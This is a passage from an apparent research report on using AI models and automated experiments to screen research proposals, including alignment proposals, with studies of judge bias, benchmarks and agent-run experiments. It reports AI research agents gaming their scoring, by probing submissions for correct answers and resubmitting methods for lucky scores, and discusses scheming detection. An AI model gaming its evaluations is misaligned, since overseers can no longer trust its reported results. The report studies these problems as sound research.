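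A correlation of 0.70 is far higher than any in the studies of human experts' forecasts, except for one early set of inventions. But the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which widened the range of outcomes and made the ideas easier to tell apart. If sincere proposals varied half as much, the same judge's correlation would fall to about 0.44. The models also saw the program code for each idea, which a screener reading proposals would not have. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in results on one task and 2% on another.

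A forecast may be more useful once an experiment has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol chose which training runs to continue after a fifth of the budget had been used. In early-stage training of language models, this method used 34% to 43% less computation than continuing the runs that were ahead, and the final result was almost the same. The method gave no advantage in fine-tuning or in reinforcement learning, where models learn from rewards.

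### Style, length and order

Researchers can test whether wording affects a judge by changing the wording of an idea while keeping the idea the same. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 600 ideas from conference papers and had a model write 15 versions of each. Some versions used grand claims, extra words or a more confident tone. Others removed the idea's substance, added a logical flaw, or combined such a weakness with persuasive language.

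Across four general-purpose models, a plain version of a strong idea scored higher than a hyped version of a weak one only 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so this isn't quite as bad as it looks. Without background literature, the rate ranged from 94% for one small Qwen model to 1% for a small Llama model. All the judges were small or open models, and stronger commercial ones may do better. Testing the commercial models on a few dozen ideas would take little time.

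Style also affected which ideas would be chosen. When Ji and colleagues changed the style of all 600 ideas in the same way, about 16% of the top 30 were replaced by others. The effect could be larger if only some authors polished their proposals.

Instructing the judge to watch for style raised its success rate only from 55% to 57%. The rate rose to 90% when a separate model, trained to detect style, labelled the style of each idea and the judge was instructed not to reward it. The judges also became better at recognising changes in substance. A detector trained on familiar tricks may still miss new ones.

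A judge can ignore style and still judge ideas badly. One model designed for reviewing papers seemed almost unaffected by style when it also received background literature, but it gave nearly everything the same mark and never ranked a stronger version of an idea above a weaker one. A test for bias therefore needs to include some ideas that are better than others.

Wen and colleagues tested for length bias by comparing their system's accuracy on pairs where the longer description had won and pairs where the shorter one had. They found a slight preference for longer descriptions and a stronger one for specialised ideas. The system was right 81% of the time when the more specialised idea had won, but 62% when it had lost. A word limit reduces differences in length, but it won't stop a judge from favouring technical detail. Adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas had little effect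 on this system, though removing names is an easy precaution with any judge.

When a model judges each pair of proposals in both orders, the share of verdicts that change shows how strong its position bias is, and recording those pairs as ties keeps position from deciding the winner. Swapping the order can't reveal or correct a preference for long or polished text, which affects both orders in the same way.

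### Preference for a model's own work

A model could favour its own ideas because they are good, so a test for self-preference has to control for quality. Bansal and colleagues compared each model's forecast for an idea with other models' forecasts for the same idea, after adjusting for each model's general optimism. Models were 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas, with a margin of error of about 0.07. This is good evidence against a large bias in this task, but predicting a test score may leave less room for self-preference than judging which proposal is more interesting.

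Bansal and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which language model judges rated their own outputs higher. Part of that preference disappeared when researchers controlled for the quality of the answers and the judge.

A model might also favour text that another AI helped to write. In Chen, Pradhan and colleagues' study, human reviewers gave the same average marks to proposals from student teams with AI help and teams without it. GPT-4.1 marked the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher than the others. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the reviewers was largest for breadth of application, where GPT-4.1 marked the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher and the reviewers marked them 0.16 points lower. This evidence is only suggestive, because chance could explain the overall difference between GPT-4.1 and the reviewers, and the two kinds of team had worked on mostly different questions.

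Using a judge model from a different company than the model that wrote the proposals, as Jiang did, should reduce any preference for a model's own work, but it would not remove a general preference for AI-assisted writing. To test for that preference, a funder can have people mark a sample of proposals written with and without AI, then check whether the model's marks are higher relative to theirs for the AI-assisted proposals.

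### When authors write for the judge

An author who can use the same language model as the funder can rewrite a proposal many times and submit the version with the highest score. In the screening model used throughout this report, suppose a judge with r = 0.5 keeps the top 10% of proposals, and wording accounts for half of the random variation in its scores. An average proposal then has a 7% chance of passing. If its author is the only one to submit the best-scoring of 20 versions, that chance rises to about 42%, close to the 45% chance for a proposal at the top-1% line that wasn't optimized this way.

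In this simple model, most of the harm comes from some authors trying harder than others. If everyone chose the best of 20 versions, all the scores would rise together, and the ranking would become slightly more accurate because wording would vary less. In practice, effort would vary widely. An AI system that writes thousands of proposals could also change the ideas themselves, dropping anything the judge tends to mark down. Jiang warns that training idea generators to raise a judge's scores could produce many impressive but empty proposals.

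Judges trained on experimental results can also be gamed. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system as a reward for training idea generators. The generators would then learn to write ideas that score well, and these could be quite unlike the published methods the system was trained on. Its 77% accuracy on those methods may not hold for the new ideas.

Rewriting can also improve a proposal. In the student study, human reviewers' overall marks rose by 0.18 points after a week of revision, so a higher score from a model doesn't prove that the author has gamed the model. A funder can check by having a second judge, one the authors can't use, mark both versions. If the first judge's score rises sharply and the second's does not, the changes probably exploit a quirk of the first. The second judge should be a person for at least some proposals, because different models share many errors.

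Another defence is to have a model rewrite every proposal in plain language and a fixed format before judging. This reduces the advantage of polished writing, but it can damage the idea. People checked 40 of Ji and colleagues' plain versions and found two that had not preserved the substance. At that rate, rewriting would alter the content of 50 proposals in 1,000 before they reached the judge. Human authors could approve the plain versions of their proposals. For AI-generated proposals, a reader could check those that scored much worse after rewriting.

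## Testing proposals instead of reading them

Rewriting a proposal can raise its score with a judge, but it doesn't change what happens when somebody tries the idea, which readers have to guess. Two linked studies from Stanford University checked such guesses by collecting ratings of the same ideas, first as proposals and later as finished projects.

### The same ideas before and after the work

In the first study, which also produced the duplicate count given earlier, Si and colleagues asked 49 researchers to each propose a better way to word prompts, the instructions people give language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics and ranked the distinct ones. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

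On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference could be due to chance. Feasibility seems to have mattered little to the reviewers' overall scores, which correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of those they had worked on. The reviewers agreed with one another 56% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%.

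In the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers chose their topics but were assigned ideas at random. They spent an average of 103 hours each and could change details of the experiments but not the method. Each wrote a four-page paper, and 58 reviewers then judged the papers and code, again without knowing whether the ideas came from the AI or a human.

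| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

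Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Once they had results, reviewers noticed methods that barely beat a simple prompt, missing comparisons with earlier work, and heavy computing requirements. Carrying out the projects also exposed impractical plans. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist, and six called for human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six projects did not change the main result.

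Luck probably exaggerated the contrast. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with an average of about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas they carried out had scored 4.8, compared with an average of 5.1. Measured from the first study's averages, scores fell by about 1.4 points for the AI ideas and 0.3 for the human ideas, which is still a large difference.

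A funder who ranked AI and human ideas together by the first set of reviews would have favoured the AI ideas for an advantage that later disappeared. The reviews were also little help in choosing among ideas from the same source. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. Pooling the two gives about 0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way. This is consistent with reviews that predict nothing, but also with the accuracy of about 0.25 estimated earlier for a single reader.

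All the ideas concerned prompting, which needs little equipment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind the models of late 2026. A newer model might propose ideas that hold up better when tested, or it might just write more convincing proposals. The final scores were still opinions, though better informed than the earlier ones.

Few funders could screen proposals this way. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each project cost about $2,660 before computing costs, enough to pay for 106 of the $25 reviews in the first study.

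### When software runs the experiment

In machine learning an experiment is a computer program, so an AI agent can write and run it. The system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a batch of ideas in plain language, has a model write the code for each, runs the programs in parallel and reports the scores. On one task, improving a small model's mathematics, ten rounds of proposing and testing raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On another, training a small language model quickly, the system cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human enthusiasts had already reached 2.1 minutes.

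An automated test can reject a good idea because the code written to test it has a bug. On the mathematics task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own ideas to run, but GPT-5 got only 42% of Sonnet's ideas to run. A laboratory that used GPT-5 and counted every crash as a failed idea would have rejected more than half of Sonnet's ideas for reasons that may have been unrelated to their quality. A crash should lead to another attempt, perhaps by a different model, before anyone drops the idea.

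Si and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas that scored well. Its average idea improved, but its best did not. Ideas that took the model longer to reason out crashed more often when tested, and crashes received no reward, so the model learned to propose simple changes. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two, up from 51 at the start.

### Successive halving

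Even automated experiments take time, and most of that time goes to ideas that turn out to be poor. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) studies a simple way to reduce this waste, called successive halving. A laboratory tests every idea briefly, drops the worse half, tests the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. Each round gets the same share of the budget, so the time per idea doubles as the number of ideas halves. Here is the schedule for 64 ideas and 384 hours of computing.

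| Round | Ideas tested | Extra hours for each | Total hours each has had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 31 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 63 |

Each round takes 64 hours, for a total of 384. Giving all 64 ideas the full 63 hours would take 4,032 hours, more than ten times as much. Dividing the 384 hours equally would give each idea only six.

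The early rounds don't need to be very accurate, because each removes only half of the ideas.

The main danger is eliminating an idea that starts slowly. Suppose method A scores 60 after an hour and never gets past 65, while method B scores 50 after an hour and would reach 80 after twenty hours. If most other methods do as well as A, the first round eliminates B. Repeating the one-hour test would not change this, because B really is behind at that point.

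Jamieson and Talwalkar show when an early comparison reliably identifies the better of two ideas. If the ideas will end at 70 and 74 points, the better one must be ahead once each is less than two points from its final score. But nobody knows in advance how long the scores will take to get that close, so a laboratory can never rule out that it dropped the best idea.

How often this matters depends on how often a method that is behind later overtakes the others. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) points out that halving methods rest on the implicit assumption that this won't happen. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of how learning methods improve with more data, provides a direct test. Successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best method when the methods rarely overtook one another, but it succeeded less often when overtaking was common.

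*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) recommends running several schedules, some with many ideas and short first tests, others with fewer ideas and longer ones. A laboratory could follow the schedule above, then spend another 384 hours on a schedule that starts 16 ideas with six hours each, and a further 384 hours on six ideas that each get 64 hours whatever their early results. This triples the total hours but gives ideas that start slowly a chance in the second and third groups. If past experiments show that good ideas usually do well early, the laboratory can put most of its hours into the first schedule.

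### Whether a small test predicts a large one

A quick test is often smaller as well as shorter. *ScientistTwo* (2026), an automated research system, first tries an idea on part of a benchmark. If the idea doesn't consistently beat the existing method, the system tries a limited number of repairs before dropping it. Only successful ideas go on to the full benchmark. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) describes a system that runs a small pilot only when its records of earlier experiments can't settle the question, and adds the result to those records.

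Such a test is useful only if the ideas that do best at small scale also tend to do best at large scale. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared small and large models trained on different mixtures of data, in more than 20,000 runs. At the usual learning rates, which set how far a model adjusts at each step, the correlation between the small and large models' rankings of the mixtures was below 0.75. At much lower learning rates it rose above 0.92, so a change in the test's design made it more accurate without making it larger.

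According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), people distrust small tests mainly because small models are much more sensitive to their settings, so an idea can lose because nobody tuned it properly. The paper presents small experiments as a promising way to compare model designs, but a less promising way to compare training data. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) adds that no number of small runs can prove that a result will carry over to a larger scale, so researchers have to do at least a few large runs.

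### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has tested whether agents can do this kind of work on alignment problems. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on a problem that may arise when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model labels examples, many of them wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

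(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they had a method that recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

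The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had screened proposals by their own judgement, they might have rejected those directions before anyone tested them, and such false rejections usually go unnoticed. However, the researchers do not report how many of their expectations were right.

During development, the team also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, much like a pile of proposals. Agents given these ideas did much worse than agents that started from vague directions and worked out the details as they went. Many of the prepared ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents wasted computing time on them. Agents also did better without a fixed procedure, because they could test an idea's main assumption with a quick experiment before committing to full training. These runs were preliminary,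 but they suggest screening broad directions and letting early results shape the details.

The agents exploited the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which were correct. Others trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest run. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, which let it ignore the weak teacher. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

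The 0.97 may therefore partly reflect what the agents learned about one test. To check, the researchers tried two of the methods on new tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also applied a top method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew too little information from the larger model, and that a better version might still work.

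### Agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader experiment. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Its score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed, combined across several benchmarks so that it had to improve all of them. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

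For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running all five agents for that long would cost about $130 in model fees, at $4 an hour each, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

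People wrote down ideas without ever seeing results, whereas the agents could test a method, find out what went wrong and try again. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities, and a few rounds of testing might have fixed that. Because the tasks differed, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, so the winner's curse inflates it. Each problem had only about four human ideas, which leaves much less room for luck.

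How much better the agents look also depends on which proposals are compared. Anthropic's summary compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap on deception, with the average of six human proposals, which closed 20%. It also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

Tests that the agents didn't use in their search give firmer evidence. On all ten problems, the top method still beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and most reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents situations to provoke another. These tests compare the methods with untrained models, so they don't show that the agents would still beat people by the same margin.

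Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. One team working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) had only one benchmark to improve. Its winning proposal closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two related benchmarks it closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%.

The agents' scores were also more useful for finding bad methods than for choosing among good ones. On the Petri audit for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one from near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The pattern was much the same for prompt injection, with most of the improvement coming by the middle of the ranking. These results cover only four methods on each of two problems, but they are a reason to send several high-scoring methods to a better test instead of just the winner.

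A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model," one reasoned. None of the methods the researchers reported came from those 39 attempts.

### Keeping the search varied

In both studies, agents left to choose their own approach tended to settle on a few approaches. In the April study, they concentrated on methods such as having a model learn from its own answers. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, the agents kept exploring, improved faster and reached a higher final score.

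In August, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used one published technique. This time, different starting points did not help. On the problem of disguised harmful requests, the researchers compared teams whose five agents each began with a different human idea, teams whose agents shared one human idea, and teams with none. The teams with different ideas began with more variety but lost that advantage within about 20 methods. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance.

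The August test is the stronger evidence because it ran seven teams of each kind, while the April test compared single teams. But the April agents got broad directions, whereas the August agents got specific ideas they were allowed to abandon. Giving agents different first ideas may not be enough to keep them working on different methods once they can all see which method is doing best.

Chen and colleagues also tried forcing the agents to be original. In two extra runs, on flattery and power seeking, a method could be tested only if a Claude model with web search rated it above 60 out of 100 for how much it would surprise a researcher. The winning methods were much more novel than the human ideas and the winners of ordinary runs. On the benchmarks, the novel winner beat the ordinary one on flattery and roughly matched it on power seeking. In the Petri audit, the novel winner was far safer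 than the ordinary one on power seeking, but it was worse on flattery, where it was barely better than no training.

With one run on each problem, this can't show whether novel methods are better on average, but it does show that a novelty filter can lead to a strong method that an ordinary search missed. The flattery result is also a warning, because the benchmarks and the audit ranked the two methods in opposite orders.

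### When a test should replace a reader

Testing a proposal can now cost less than having an expert read it. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost at most $960 in model fees, or about $6 for each of some 150 methods, plus the computing for training and scoring. One expert review in the Stanford study cost $25. At these prices, a laboratory has little reason to pay someone to predict a result it could measure. When a test costs thousands of dollars or takes months, readers still have to shorten the list first.

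The test must also measure something close to the real goal. Its screening accuracy is roughly:

r = fidelity × √repeatability

Fidelity here is the correlation the test would have with the goal if it had no random error, and repeatability is the correlation between two runs of the same test. With a fidelity of 0.5 and a repeatability of 0.64, the test's actual correlation with the goal, r, is 0.4. A screen that keeps a tenth of the proposals would have a 35% chance of keeping one that just makes the top 1%, compared with 23% for a single reader with r = 0.25. Repeating the test many times could raise r to at most 0.5, and raising it further would require a test with higher fidelity.

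A test can be accurate for most proposals and very inaccurate for a few. In the weak-to-strong study, methods that relied on reinforcement learning mostly failed because the models were too small, and might work on more capable ones. Before testing, a reader or a model could therefore check whether each idea might fail the test and still be right. Ideas that might should go to a reader or a larger experiment. Identifying them takes less expertise than predicting which ideas will succeed.

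Finally, the laboratory needs a check that is kept out of the search and uses different data, preferably with a different kind of measurement. Agents should not see its results while they are still working, because they could then optimize for it over repeated attempts. The check also stops being independent once it is used to choose the winner, so the August team picked its methods with one unseen benchmark and then tested them with the Petri audit. A laboratory that can run only one such check could apply it to five or ten quite different methods from the upper part of the ranking, then rerun the best one on fresh data before relying on its score.

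## Screening proposals for alignment research

Experiments can't settle some choices between alignment proposals. For example, a laboratory might have to choose between studying how an AI system could learn to evade its safeguards and working out what evidence would show that a system is honest. Both projects may be worthwhile, so researchers have to use their judgement. If they want to hand part of the choice to a model, they need a way to check how good its judgement is.

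### A benchmark made from preferences

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark to measure how well models judge AI safety proposals. They started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in experimental safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have prompted them, such as why defences that do well in standard tests fail against new attacks. It then wrote 80 proposals for each question, which were narrowed to three through several rounds of automated selection and some human feedback. With 45 questions, this gave 135 proposals.

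The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues found that resemblance was a useful sign of quality but also made the proposals less novel. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how anyone would judge a really strange idea.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. For each question, four of them read the three proposals, spending about six minutes on each. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical chatbot idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

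The two pairs did not discuss the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could check each researcher's preferences against those of two people who had not influenced that researcher.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, 53% agreement implies a correlation of only about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. The square-root estimate used earlier for grant reviewers would put each researcher's accuracy at about 0.3 at most, although sampling error means the limit could be nearer 0.5.

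Discussion did not raise agreement overall. The only clear agreement, 68%, came from researchers who were strongly confident after talking, in about a fifth of the comparisons. Averaging a confident researcher's first score with the partner's gave 57%, so the conversation may have added something that averaging can't. But the 68% comes from 58 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A laboratory that copied this procedure would still have to decide what to do with the other four-fifths of comparisons.

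Baig and colleagues had a model read transcripts of the discussions and sort 129 disagreements by main cause. About a third arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, one didn't know of earlier work, or both found the text confusing. Rereading or a literature search might resolve many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and a small experiment might settle some of those. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease of completion. More evidence won't resolve these, so the laboratory has to decide which of the three matters most.

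### How the models did

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

They then tested 19 models. Each model received the researchers' instructions and saw every pair of proposals in both orders, and its answers were averaged. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' choice on 60% of pairs, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

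Even the best score, 60%, may owe a lot to luck. If 19 models each guessed independently on 92 unrelated pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. The actual scores averaged 52% and varied about as much as guesses would. This calculation is rough because the models share errors and many of the pairs share proposals, but the ranking of the models means very little.

Fable 5 scored higher with more reasoning, which is better evidence that it has some skill. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both tests. Still, a gain of 12 percentage points is only 11 pairs, and both tests used the same set of pairs.

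The order of the proposals affected the models' judgments, as it does for language model judges generally. Reversing a pair changed the probability a model gave by 4 to 25 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Some of that change was unrelated to order, because repeating the question in the same order also changed the answer. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to agree less with the researchers, even after their answers were averaged over both orders.

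Researchers and models were instructed to judge the proposals themselves, not how well they answered the motivating question. But when two proposals had been written for the same question, models based 42% of their verdicts mainly on how well each answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs from 29% to 47%, or from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. There were only 18 such pairs.

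This matters to a funder because applicants to a call for proposals usually all answer the same question. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, but on only 31% of the pairs written for the same question. A funder that wants direct answers might be happy for a judge to reward them, but if the question is only meant to start people thinking, it may be better not to show it to the judge.

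Adding examples of the researchers' past judgements to the instructions helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

### What the result supports

Nobody carried out the 50 proposals, so TASTE measures only whether a model shares researchers' preferences. A model with a perfect score could stand in for those researchers, but it would also repeat their mistakes. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferred choices, and for 16 pairs most of the other researchers' scores contradicted the preferred choice.

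The benchmark also uses only easy pairs. The scores in each pair had to differ by two points, so a judge never has to choose between a 4 and a 5, as a laboratory with one place left would. A real set of proposals would also contain many pairs on which no researcher felt confident.

The human figure of 77% is uncertain too. It ranged from 70% to 82% under other ways of limiting repeated proposals, and was about 70% on the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals. On 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Baig and colleagues also tested their filters on the same data they used to estimate agreement, which may make the estimate too high. But many of their comparisons use scores from two people who may use the scale differently, which lowers the estimate.

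TASTE is therefore good evidence against letting these models reject alignment proposals on their own, but weak evidence about how far they fall short of a good researcher. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, predicted machine-learning results well in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. It may also be better at judging alignment proposals, although predicting a result is a different task from deciding whether that result is worth having.

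Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was newer. The models' judgments of importance closely matched their own overall preferences but were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences. Their judgments of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51, yet barely influenced the models' own choices. Choosing the proposal a model picked as newer might therefore have matched the researchers' preferences more closely than asking the model which proposal was better, though nobody has tried this on fresh pairs.

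The researchers favoured novel proposals, whereas novel proposals scored lower in the medical school's competition. This may be because the researchers were told to penalise ideas that repeated published work, and because the earlier selection had probably removed the oddest proposals.

Baig and colleagues also describe a small blind trial. In December 2025 they chose their two favourites from 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in a real selection meeting for the fellowship. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 proposals and the other came last. The trial shows how differently two groups of safety researchers can see the same idea, though two proposals are too few to show much about AI-generated research.

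### Measuring citations or arguments instead

TastyBench, a 2025 benchmark mentioned by Baig and colleagues, tests whether models can predict a ranking of papers by how fast they collected citations. The models compared short summaries of the main ideas in 38 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning. Three leading models of the time all predicted the ranking poorly.

TastyBench avoids relying on a few researchers' opinions by using citations, but these may be a bad guide to a paper's value for safety. A paper showing that a popular safeguard fails could be extremely valuable and still get fewer citations than a trick for improving mathematics scores. The benchmark also included only papers with at least 20 citations, which made them harder to tell apart, and its summaries left out details that might have helped distinguish them.

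A third approach is to judge arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts rated critiques of short position texts on topics including AI safety and ethics. They judged how central the criticised point was, how strongly the critique attacked it, and whether the critique's claims were correct. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined a larger version of this dataset with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. On their scale, 0 is random guessing and about 91 is the best score they think possible. Opus 5 scored 73.6, the highest of any model, and leading models' scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

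By contrast, Opus 5 was close to guessing on TASTE. One possible reason is that a critique contains a specific claim that a model can check, while a preference between two proposals also depends on predictions and priorities. The argument ratings may also have been easier to match because they followed a detailed rubric and one expert rated nearly all the arguments. Cooper and colleagues did find that experts agreed with each other much more than models agreed with the experts.

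These results suggest using a model to find objections and leaving the choice of proposals to people. A model could write the most serious objection to each proposal, and a researcher could decide whether it is correct and whether it matters. Those questions are narrower than which of two proposals is better. No study has tested this as a screen for research proposals, and it could miss flaws that neither the model nor the researcher thought of.

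### Why mistakes may survive review

The problem is worse if researchers' judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could lead people to trust a dangerous AI system even if the research agents aren't trying to deceive anybody. Their argument has four main steps.

One purpose of alignment research is to estimate the chance that a laboratory's next system is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. To justify using the system, the estimate must be both low enough and accurate.

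Second, making that estimate involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in staged situations, and then judge how far the result applies to real ones. Bowkis and colleagues count deciding which research directions deserve resources as one of these tasks, and that includes screening proposals.

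Adding readers doesn't help if they all find the same bad argument convincing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Consulting more of these physicists probably would not have corrected the mistake, but experiments and a better theory eventually did.

Mistakes in AI-generated research will be harder to find than those in human research. Training an AI on human approval teaches it to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the remaining ones will tend to be those people miss. Some may also be mistakes no human would make. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model. The volume of work will also put reviewers under pressure to hurry, and some future arguments may be too difficult for people to follow at all.

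Even without such training, screening can raise the share of surviving proposals that have subtle flaws. Suppose a pile contains 100 sound proposals, 800 with an obvious flaw and 100 with a subtle one. A reviewer rejects 95% of the proposals with obvious flaws, 10% of those with subtle flaws and none of the sound ones.

| | At the start | After one reading | After two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
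| Sound | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Obvious flaw | 800 | 40 | 2 |
| Subtle flaw | 100 | 90 | 81 |

After two readings, 45% of the surviving proposals are still flawed, but hardly any have obvious flaws, so somebody inspecting them would probably conclude that the screen had worked very well. A third reading by similar people would remove few of the 81 flawed proposals, whereas a different kind of check might remove many.

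Correlated errors also affect which proposals should be selected together. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If there is a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that would make them all miss it, the chance is at least one in ten. Selecting the ten highest-scoring proposals could easily produce such a set, especially if one model wrote them. A slightly weaker proposal that doesn't depend on the shared assumption may be worth more than a tenth strong proposal that does.

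Trial and error may catch mistakes in alignment research too late. In most sciences, a false result eventually causes problems and someone finds out why, but in alignment those problems could come from a powerful system already in use.

Bowkis and colleagues argue about what is likely, but don't measure how often it would happen. Their argument also applies more directly to believing a result than to funding a proposal, since a badly chosen project might only waste a month. Their point about systematic errors still undermines any plan to fix screening just by training a model to imitate more researchers, because the model would learn the errors too.

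### Which alignment work people can judge

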